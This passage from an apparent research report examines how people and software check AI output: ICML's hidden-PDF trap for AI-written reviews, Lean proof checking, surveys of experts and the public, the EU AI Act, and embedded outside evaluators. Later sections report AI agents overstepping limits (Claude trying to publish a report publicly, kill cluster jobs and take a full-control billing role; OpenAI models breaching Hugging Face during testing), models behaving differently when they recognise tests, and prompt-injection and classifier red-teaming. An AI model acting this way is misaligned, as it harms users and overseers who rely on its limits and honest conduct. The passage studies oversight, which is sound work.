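2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match.

The chance of picking any given pair of phrases was below one in ten billion, so a match was very unlikely to be a coincidence. The organisers estimated a 0.0001 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review.

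ICML found AI use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use it. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in connection with their own submissions, and ICML rejected the 497 papers involved. It also deleted the 795 reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

We can't compare this 1% with ICLR's 21%. ICML looked only for violations of Policy A, and its trap caught reviewers only if they gave the PDF to a model, the model followed the hidden instruction and they left both phrases in the review. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but the trap was publicly known for nearly the whole review period.

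The third condition makes the trap a rough test of whether reviewers checked the model's text, as well as of their honesty. The phrases resemble the planted command in Anthropic's experiment, since a reviewer who read the text and questioned a phrase could have removed it. At least 795 times, the reviewer left the phrases in. Some may have blended in too well for a careful reader to notice, though, and ICML can't count the reviewers who removed them, so the share who caught them is unknown.

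### What Lean guarantees

In mathematics, a program can check a proof completely. Lean is a language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and a few basic axioms by fixed rules. It checks long proofs as reliably as short ones, and it applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote them. This is a far stronger check than a test suite, because a proof covers every case.

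Lean can't check whether a formal statement says what its author meant. Suppose someone mixes up two symbols and defines a "special" number as one that is both above 5 and below 3, then proves that every special number is prime. Lean will accept the proof because there are no special numbers, and therefore no exceptions. A person has to notice that the definition is wrong. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* warns, in discussing an earlier set of OpenAI results, that having Lean proofs doesn't establish that the theorems are the ones announced.

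That warning matters more because of how OpenAI produced its results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the same model that had found the arguments, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. The formal statement, unlike the kernel, depends on the model, so if the model has misunderstood the problem, the same mistake can end up in both the manuscript and the Lean code, as it did in the code and tests for the online shop's free delivery.

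### The matrix multiplication proof

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a 111-page AI-generated paper proving that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that researchers had asked for more than fifty years how few steps a computer could in principle use to multiply two matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The exponent, written ω, is the smallest number for which a computer can multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices in roughly *n*^ω steps when *n* is very large. The method taught in school takes about *n*³ steps. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is a trillion steps, compared with about a billion at *n*^(9/4), ignoring constant factors. Many had expected ω to be 2, which would mean about 100 million steps.

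The result's upper bound is easier to check than its lower bound. The upper bound, which OpenAI had shown in October, is that a method with exponent 9/4 exists. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) writes up that proof and gives an explicit procedure, so readers can follow each step and try it on examples. The lower bound is that no method can do better. Nobody can try every possible method, so confidence in the lower bound depends entirely on its proof.

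The exact wording of the Lean definition of ω matters most for the lower bound. If the definition had accidentally covered only one family of methods, the kernel would have accepted a proof that no method in that family beats 9/4, even though a faster method could still exist outside it. A person has to read the definition and confirm that it covers every method it should.

In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), the outside group Go Check Yourself rebuilt OpenAI's 592 Lean files using only Lean's standard mathematical library, which tests whether the proof relies on hidden assumptions from elsewhere. The group then ran all 95,910 definitions and theorems through two separate checking programs, so that a bug in one would be unlikely to let a mistake through, and both programs accepted the proof.

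The group also looked for gaps between the Lean code and what people might conclude from the paper. For one step, which concerns deciding whether all the items in a list are different, OpenAI had formalized a lower bound for a particular kind of network but not for general Boolean circuits, the standard model of computer hardware. Go Check Yourself proved the link between the two in Lean. It also constructed an example to show that the statement applied to something, unlike the one about "special" numbers above, which was true only because no such numbers existed.

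*OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians noticed, by reading the proof, that this step settled a question about circuits that had been open since the 1970s. Nobody at OpenAI had realised. The kernel could not have shown this, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is interesting.

Lean greatly reduces what people have to read. Its kernel checks the tens of thousands of intermediate steps, so people can concentrate on the final statement and the definitions it uses. This spares them the prolonged monitoring for rare faults that Bainbridge warned about. But someone still has to understand the subject well enough to see that a definition is subtly wrong, and the method works only for claims that people can express in Lean.

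### When the checker is wrong

Most research calculations have no Lean proof, so researchers often judge an AI's answer against an expert's. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that the expert's answer can be less reliable than the AI's. They collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, each with a hard-to-guess answer. A typical problem would take a leading specialist about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running as an agent with web access, solved 49 of them at an average cost of $2.33.

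Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every case. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems, so some of the errors may have come from AI.

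When an agent makes fewer mistakes than the expert checking it, the expert is more likely to be the one who is wrong when they disagree. Suppose an expert gets 92 of 100 problems right and an agent gets 98, and they never get the same problem wrong. They will disagree on 10 problems, and the expert will be wrong on 8 of them. If she rejects every answer that differs from her own, she will throw out 8 right answers to stop 2 wrong ones. She would do better to check both solutions whenever they disagree, as the physicists did.

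Answers that agree also deserve some suspicion. The physicists had reason to look again only where the answers differed, so a mistake shared by the expert and the agent would have counted as a success. Different models do make the same mistakes. On one problem about black holes, three of the weaker agents without web access all calculated lengths where they needed areas. With web access, two of them copied formulas for five dimensions, although the problem had four. A researcher who asked those two agents and took their agreement as confirmation would have been misled.

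Chandra and colleagues say that some of the weaker agents' errors would have been obvious to an expert, so human checking still works well for those tools. The strongest agents make fewer errors, and theirs are harder to spot. With web access, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 problems. In one of its failures, it used the starting conditions from a relevant published paper instead of the slightly different ones in the question. An expert who checked only the method and the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

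## How practitioners compare with the general public

Most comparisons between AI practitioners and the general public come from surveys, but the two groups rarely answer the same questions. In the largest survey where they did, by the Pew Research Center, AI experts expected far more good from AI than the public did, but were about as worried about wrong answers and weak regulation.

### Pew's survey of experts and the public

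*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares Pew surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, conducted between August and October 2024. Pew recruited the adults by randomly sampling home addresses and weighted their answers to match the population. It found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the exact make-up of that group, so the results describe only the experts who replied.

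| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |
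| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |

The gaps in the first four rows are between 36 and 52 percentage points, while the last three are about four points or less. The last row is closest to this report's subject, and it does not suggest that experts trust AI's answers more than the public does. But the question was about *people* getting inaccurate information, and an expert may worry about other people's mistakes while trusting herself to spot errors.

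Some of the difference in optimism comes from the experts being mostly men. Among them, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, so the overall figure of 56% implies about three men for every woman. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, and the gap with the public would have been about 33 points instead of 39.

### Is the gap widening?

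*AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reuses Pew's figures from 2024 for its main comparison of experts with the public. Those figures come from a survey carried out once, so they can't show whether the gap between the two groups is growing. The press nevertheless took the report as evidence of a growing divide, as in The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026).

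The report also found that the typical expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the typical member of the public expected 10%. The report's list of highlights gives the experts' figure as 80%, which is almost certainly a misprint, because its chart shows a difference of 8.2 points between the two groups.

Pew surveyed the public again in February 2026, but not experts. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society. The share was 17% in 2024, although the earlier question was about the effect on the United States. The public therefore seems about as pessimistic as before, and the gap could have widened only if experts had become more optimistic.

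*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025, most of them in Europe. Only 33% of the practitioners took a favourable view of AI's effect on society over the next ten years, while 51% took a negative view. Among the public, only 10% took a favourable view.

Both groups were gloomier than Pew's, but that doesn't show that opinion fell between 2024 and 2025, because the two surveys recruited people differently. Loakman and Lin found people through university email lists, social media (including Reddit) and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. They criticise Pew for relying on a standing panel, but that panel represents the American public much better than a volunteer sample represents any population. Their survey is still a useful check on Pew's, and in both, practitioners were about 3.3 times as likely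 as the public to be optimistic.

### Trust in answers and trust in AI's future

Polls of the public often use the word "trust" to mean different things. Quinnipiac University (2026) gives two years of results for a question asking Americans how much of the time they can trust information generated by AI.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI's information almost all or most of the time | 22% | 21% |
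| Trust it only some of the time | 51% | 49% |
| Trust it hardly ever | 24% | 27% |
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Think AI will do more harm than good in their daily life | 44% | 55% |

Trust in AI's answers barely changed, while use rose by 14 points and the expectation of harm by 11. The rise in expected harm, shown in the last row, could explain a headline about falling trust. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, which covers the same poll, reports that 81% would want both AI and a human doctor to read a medical scan, even if AI had proved more accurate. A Quinnipiac computer scientist took this as a sign of low trust. It could also be a sensible wish for a second check, since a less accurate doctor may still catch some of the AI's mistakes.

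How distrustful the public looks also depends on the answers a poll offers. *State of the Facts 2026* (Torres, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults polled in the summer of 2026 were not very or not at all confident that information from AI is reliable. In Quinnipiac's poll, 76% trusted it "only some of the time" or less. Someone who finds AI right about half the time, and checks what matters, could choose "only some of the time" in Quinnipiac's poll and the "somewhat confident" answer in the other.

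That summer poll was by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. It found that confidence in AI's information had improved somewhat since 2024, but 52% expected AI to do more harm than good to society over the next decade, and only 14% expected more good than harm (AP-NORC, 2026). In a separate AP-NORC poll in September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026). These findings are compatible, since a person can find a chatbot's answers reliable and still want its makers to slow down.

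General questions about AI can draw much more favourable answers. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that in early October 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Gallup (2026), however, found that attitudes became less positive in 2026 after improving for two years.

Trust in the people in charge of AI is a separate matter, and it varies with political party. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes surveys from late 2024 and the summer of 2026, between which confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The overall figure hardly changed. A change in chatbots' accuracy can't explain why the two parties moved in opposite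 directions, so the question must largely measure something else, probably how people feel about the government and companies behind AI.

Pew found a similar shift in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% in 2024 to 61%, while the share among Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%.

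### Do other workers check less than developers?

The best-known figure on how workers in general check AI comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study partly funded by the consulting firm KPMG. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including over 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

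The 66% includes everyone who reports what Gillespie and colleagues call complacent use at least "rarely", so a single lapse can be enough to count a worker who otherwise always checks. A worker who skips the check 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of having skipped it at least once after 10 uses, and an 87% chance after 200. The measure therefore makes very frequent users, such as practitioners, look careless.

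The remaining 34% presumably never rely on output they haven't evaluated. In Sonar's survey, which has the closest figure for developers, 48% completely agreed that they always check AI code before committing it. Developers may therefore check more consistently than other workers. But Sonar recruited some respondents from a forum about its code-checking software, and running a program once might count as checking it but not as evaluating its accuracy.

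In the Melbourne study, between 62% and 67% of workers in information technology trusted AI at work, compared with 52% of all employees. After accounting for how often people used AI, Gillespie and colleagues found no difference between industries in complacent or inappropriate use. This is a weak test of how programmers check AI output, because the IT industry employs many people who don't write code and inappropriate use includes things like uploading company secrets. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that technical workers are more careful than others.

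Knowledge of AI and trust in it may have opposite effects on how critically technical workers use it. In the study's statistical model, employees who knew more about AI engaged with its output more critically (a coefficient of 0.41), while those who trusted it more engaged less critically (−0.24). Workers with AI training were more likely than others to engage critically most of the time (53% against 40%), but also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). The same worker can be in both groups, because an occasional lapse counts as complacency.

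People often act on unchecked AI answers outside work too. In a May 2026 poll of 1,501 US adults, more than a quarter had acted in the past week on an AI answer without checking it, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Gottfried and colleagues found that only about half of adults use chatbots, so the share among chatbot users could be over half. Among all adults who use chatbots or read AI summaries in search results, it would be about four in ten. Many of these answers may have been about things like cooking times, where a mistake does little harm.

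Practitioners aren't obviously more cautious than the general public in choosing their tools. Among people who used AI at work, Loakman and Lin found that 55% of practitioners used only tools that their employer had neither required nor recommended, compared with 43% of the public. But many of the practitioners were academics, whose universities may not recommend tools at all, and employers don't necessarily forbid the tools they haven't recommended.

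### Why editing isn't checking

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults about ten kinds of work, such as analysing data and designing software. Workers used 66% of AI outputs as produced or with only minor edits. They revised 27% more extensively and mostly redid or heavily reworked 5%. The Melbourne study also reports a figure of 66%, but that is the share of people who had skipped a check.

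How much workers edit AI output is a poor measure of how much they verify it. One worker might rewrite every sentence of a report in her own style and leave a wrong sales figure in it, while another might trace every figure to its source, find nothing wrong and send the report unchanged. Epoch AI's question would record heavy editing by the first and none by the second, although only the second checked the facts. Epoch AI warns that the amount of editing doesn't directly measure the quality of the output.

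Workers used only 6% of outputs unchanged, and 60% needed at least a small edit. Somebody must therefore have looked at most of them, which is verification in the loosest sense. It is also unclear how many documents these percentages represent, because workers described their usual editing for each kind of task. If someone uses AI for 300 routine summaries and one budget analysis, the two tasks would probably count equally.

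Developers in METR's 2025 trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, but the gap between that figure and the 66% doesn't necessarily mean developers are pickier. The tools in METR's trial were more than a year older. Small errors also matter more in code than in most documents, since one wrong character can stop a program from running, while a slightly clumsy email is still usable.

The table shows which of the figures in this section and earlier ones allow a fair comparison.

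| What the figures measure | Practitioners | Public or workers in general | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI's future | 56% expect a positive effect on the US | 17% | Yes. McClain and colleagues report answers to the same question |
| Trust in companies | 55% have little or no confidence in them to use AI responsibly | 59% | Yes, for the same reason |
| AI's effect over ten years | 33% take a favourable view | 10% | Partly. Loakman and Lin asked both groups, but the samples were small and not random |
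| Trust in answers | 33% trusted the accuracy of AI tools in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey | 21% told Quinnipiac University they can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | No. The scales and the kinds of output differ |
| Checking | 48% told Sonar they always check AI code before committing it | 34% never rely on unevaluated output, judging by the results of Gillespie and colleagues | Only roughly. The wording and the samples differ |
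| Changing the output | Fewer than 44% of suggestions accepted in METR's trial | 66% of outputs used with minor edits at most, according to Epoch AI | No. The tools and the tasks differ, and neither figure measures checking |

The fair comparisons between practitioners and the public are all about companies or the future. None of these surveys included the same question for both groups about how much they trust a tool's answers or how they check them.

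### Can testing explain the difference?

Practitioners rely on AI in their work more than the general public does. In Epoch AI's survey, 57% of workers who design software or computer systems used AI for that task, the highest share for any of the ten tasks. A common explanation is that programmers can run code and test it, while most people have no quick way to check an answer about something like a medical symptom. Torres reports that only 20% of US adults find it easy to verify information from AI.

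The best evidence for this explanation compares the same group of people on different tasks, because their careers, salaries and experience with AI stay the same. Developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey found AI far more useful for implementation than for communication. This fits the explanation well, though AI may simply be better at writing code than at writing to colleagues.

Other evidence fits less well. In Epoch AI's survey, only 25% of the workers who maintain records used AI to do so, the lowest share in the survey, although records are often easy to check against their source documents. The invented references in AI conference papers also show that researchers sometimes rely on AI output without checking it, even when checking would take only a minute.

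In Pew's survey, 69% of experts but only 21% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the American economy over the next 20 years, according to Stanford HAI. Testing can't explain this gap either, because nobody can test an effect that far ahead.

### Money, familiarity and who goes into AI

Financial interest could explain the gap between experts and the public, and Pew's results allow a partial test. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, almost the same as the public's 59%. Among experts at private companies, 39% did. The two groups of experts had similar confidence in the government, so those at companies weren't just more trusting in general.

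This fits the idea that people think better of an industry that pays them. But researchers who distrust AI companies may also avoid working for them, and company staff may know about safety work that outsiders don't see. University researchers can also gain from enthusiasm about AI, through grants and consulting, so they aren't a fully disinterested comparison group.

Some of Loakman and Lin's results are harder to explain by money. They asked whether companies should be able to train models on public data without explicit consent, which would benefit AI developers, and 31% of practitioners were in favour, against 4% of the public. They also asked whether AI can be creative, which has much less bearing on anyone's salary. We can calculate from the published statistics how often a randomly chosen practitioner would give a more AI-friendly answer than a randomly chosen member of the public,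 counting ties as half, so that 50% means no difference. The figure is 63% for training data and 73% for creativity. If money were the main cause, we would expect the bigger difference on training data.

Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make people optimistic by itself. Rutgers University found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. According to Gottfried and colleagues, adults under 30 use AI more than older adults but are also more likely to expect it to harm society. Nearly a third of the public respondents in Loakman and Lin's survey worked in technology outside AI, and their answers didn't differ significantly from those of the other public respondents. That group was only about 64 people, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

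Daily use of AI seems to make people more confident that they understand it without adding to their knowledge. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users averaged 49% correct, compared with 48% for all respondents. Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, although "don't know" answers may have lowered the averages. Confidence without knowledge is a poor basis for deciding how much to trust AI. Practitioners presumably know more, but the survey didn't test them separately.

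Self-selection probably explains a good part of the experts' optimism, because people who expect little good from AI are less likely to build a career on it. Income and education may also contribute. Rutgers University's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* reports that people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to use and trust AI, and AI experts tend to have both. The experts' optimism did not extend to elections, where only 11% of them expected AI to have a positive effect, close to the public's 9%.

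To separate these causes, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they start working in AI. If self-selection is the main cause, future practitioners should be more optimistic than their classmates while still students. If money or experience matters more, their views should change after they start the job. Experience should change the views of university researchers as well as company staff.

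## What the findings mean for human oversight of AI

Human oversight of AI means that people can find out what a system is doing, and can correct or stop it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. All of this depends on somebody checking. A developer who skims a code change at an online shop might let through a bug that gives some customers free delivery, but at an AI company the bug may be in the software that trains the next model or tests whether it is safe. Anthropic counts reviews of pull requests among its defences against a model that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Users of coding agents are in a similar position when they answer permission prompts, with their own files at risk.

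### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which Article 14 describes as a tendency to rely on output automatically or too much.

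These duties don't apply yet. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, from the law firm Kennedys, lists human oversight among the obligations that the European Commission proposed to postpone. The EU adopted the delay in 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

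| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, exams and credit (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as toys (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Writing software isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 doesn't generally cover code review at an AI company or permission prompts on a developer's laptop. It affects practitioners mainly when they design high-risk systems. For example, someone who builds a system for ranking job applicants must give the recruiter a workable way to overrule it.

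Staying aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough, because the 2010 review of complacency and bias found that training and instructions don't prevent it. Article 14 also sets no minimum time per decision or catch rate. A company could give its overseers a warning, a stop button and a manual without learning how many bad outputs they catch. The word "effectively" might support a stricter reading, in which the company has to show that its overseers find errors, but regulators and courts haven't yet had to decide.

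### Screening actions with software

Anthropic argues that approving an agent's actions one by one is a weak safeguard, and that people should focus on the checks they do better. Users push back on plans far more often than on single commands. A classifier applies the same test to the hundredth command as to the first, and in the planted-command experiment it stopped most dangerous commands, while people approved most of them. On this view, people should approve the plan, interrupt when the work goes wrong and review the result, while software screens the actions in between.

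Without automated screening, users often wouldn't review each action carefully themselves. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched approval prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. For these users, software that checks every action may be the only check on what the tool does.

Three incidents inside Anthropic show why plan review isn't enough by itself. In one, after Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to shut down programs across about two thousand parts of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. The classifier stopped all three. At least the first couldn't have appeared in a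 plan, because Claude was responding to an upload that failed after the plan was made. However, Anthropic chose these examples and doesn't say how many harmful actions the classifier let through.

Outside testing gives a better idea of what the classifier misses. Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety, added synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The share of all attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This suggests that the improvement was not limited to attacks Anthropic already knew about.

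In another test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried to take over agents using instructions hidden in the material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. But with the permission checks switched off, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, or about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if each model faced 720. Because the models hardly ever followed the hidden instructions even without the checks, the test could show very little about whether the classifier helped.

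The ability to intervene can also exist in name only. Nuro, a self-driving car company, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight, and its engineers find finished pull requests in the morning. Nobody is likely to interrupt an agent during the night. Oversight then consists of the plan, the classifier and the morning review, and that review depends on how well the engineer reads work she didn't see being done.

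### Whether an AI reviewer shares the author's blind spots

According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), companies typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. How much protection this adds depends on whether the two fail on the same cases. If two checks miss shares p and q of faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

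Two checks that each miss 30% of faults will together miss 9% if their misses are unrelated, 19.5% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and 30% if the correlation is 1, in which case the second check adds nothing. A company that assumes the misses are unrelated could therefore think it lets through 9 faults in 100 when it lets through about 20.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation well for an AI author and an AI reviewer. The available evidence suggests that their errors partly overlap. In the Bun rewrite, separate copies of Claude caught serious errors in code that Claude had written, but they and the tests missed at least 19 faults. In the physics calculations, two agents copied the same wrong formulas from the web.

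Experimenters could test this directly by having two different models write code for the same tasks, then having each model review all of the code. If each model finds a smaller share of the faults in its own code than the other model does, it tends to miss the kinds of faults it makes. The experimenters would need to locate the faults without relying on a third model.

A company can also reduce the overlap by giving the reviewer different information. Anthropic says it strengthened its classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. But a new model or more context about the repository wouldn't have caught the online shop's delivery fault, because nobody had written down the pricing custom it broke.

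### A named person for each decision

Software can't be held accountable for a decision, so a person should be. If an AI system refuses someone a loan, she should be able to ask a person why, and that person should have had the power to decide otherwise. Naming one person who will have to explain a code change also gives that person a reason to read it, which makes it harder for the author and the reviewer to leave the reading to each other.

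Few people defend exactly this position for every consequential decision, but several rules come close to it. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't make those people personally answerable for each outcome. ICLR held peer reviewers responsible for what AI wrote for them, and ACL likewise held authors responsible for their references. In *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Winter (2026) makes the related argument that AI undermines accountability when people can't monitor it. If that is right, naming a responsible person isn't enough, because that person must also be able to see what the system did.

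A reviewer also needs enough time. A bank employee who signs off 200 AI loan recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, she can check only 40. Suppose 10 of the 200 are wrong and she picks the 40 at random. Even if her checks never miss an error, on average she will find 2 of the errors and sign off the other 8. The bank can blame her for those 8, but her review will have done little for the applicants.

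The bank could make her responsibility real by hiring four more people or making fewer decisions. It could also use software to choose which cases she reads. If the software put 6 of the 10 wrong recommendations among her 40, she would catch 6 instead of 2. This would combine screening with personal responsibility, but the other 4 wrong recommendations would still go through with her signature.

AI companies face the same problem on a larger scale, since their agents can produce more than staff have time to read. People can still take responsibility for the checks. Sumner hadn't read all of Bun's million new lines when he merged them, but he had designed the review process and could explain what it covered and which faults got through. That kind of responsibility seems reasonable for a translated program, but it is less satisfying for a refused loan, because the applicant has a claim to have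 someone look at her own case, and good average results across all applicants don't satisfy that claim.

It is also uncertain how much accountability improves checking. A company could test this by planting errors and comparing the catch rates of people who sign their decisions with those of people who don't. If signing makes no difference, it records who was responsible but doesn't make decisions safer.

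### The case for outside assessors

Employees answer to the company whose models they check, and vendors test the software they sell. Outsiders can examine both, and several AI companies and safety organisations now say outsiders should do this from inside the company.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. But a model can do harm while only the company is using it, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Models may also behave differently when they can recognise a test. Apollo's main example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's models carried out the breach on their own during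 safety testing, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports. Testing the finished model could not have prevented the breach, because it happened during development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it offers such assessments and a monitoring tool, but its argument can be judged on its merits.

UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several practices for overseeing the most capable systems. But the institute isn't trying to impose requirements on developers, so oversight currently depends largely on what each company agrees to.

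Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead lets evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, so they can't own shares in the company.

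In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, which could be useful but isn't much of an independent check, because the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion.

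### What assessors can see

The table compares three of the arrangements. The details for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms Mowshowitz quotes. The details in the third column come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not fixed in the announcement | Four months | Six weeks |
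| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and some staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limit on publishing | – | OpenAI must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
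| What the assessor can disclose | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

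Access to people may matter more to an auditor than access to files. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none. An engineer can tell an assessor in a minute which monitor everyone ignores. But under its terms, Apollo couldn't publish that remark unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found other evidence. The rule guards against publishing gossip as fact, but it may also make employees less frank, since OpenAI could learn what they had said when Apollo asked it to confirm.

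Chiodo and the law professor Lilian Edwards both warn that assessors who share an office and Friday drinks with staff will find it harder to criticise them. Transluce has refused payment, which reduces the financial pressure but not the social pressure. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff, and it can use this approval to screen for security risks and conflicts of interest.

Models may answer differently depending on who is asking. Krywko describes an August study by Transluce in which researchers kept the task the same but changed what they told the model about the user. Answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but assessors inside a company could see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

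### What assessors can publish

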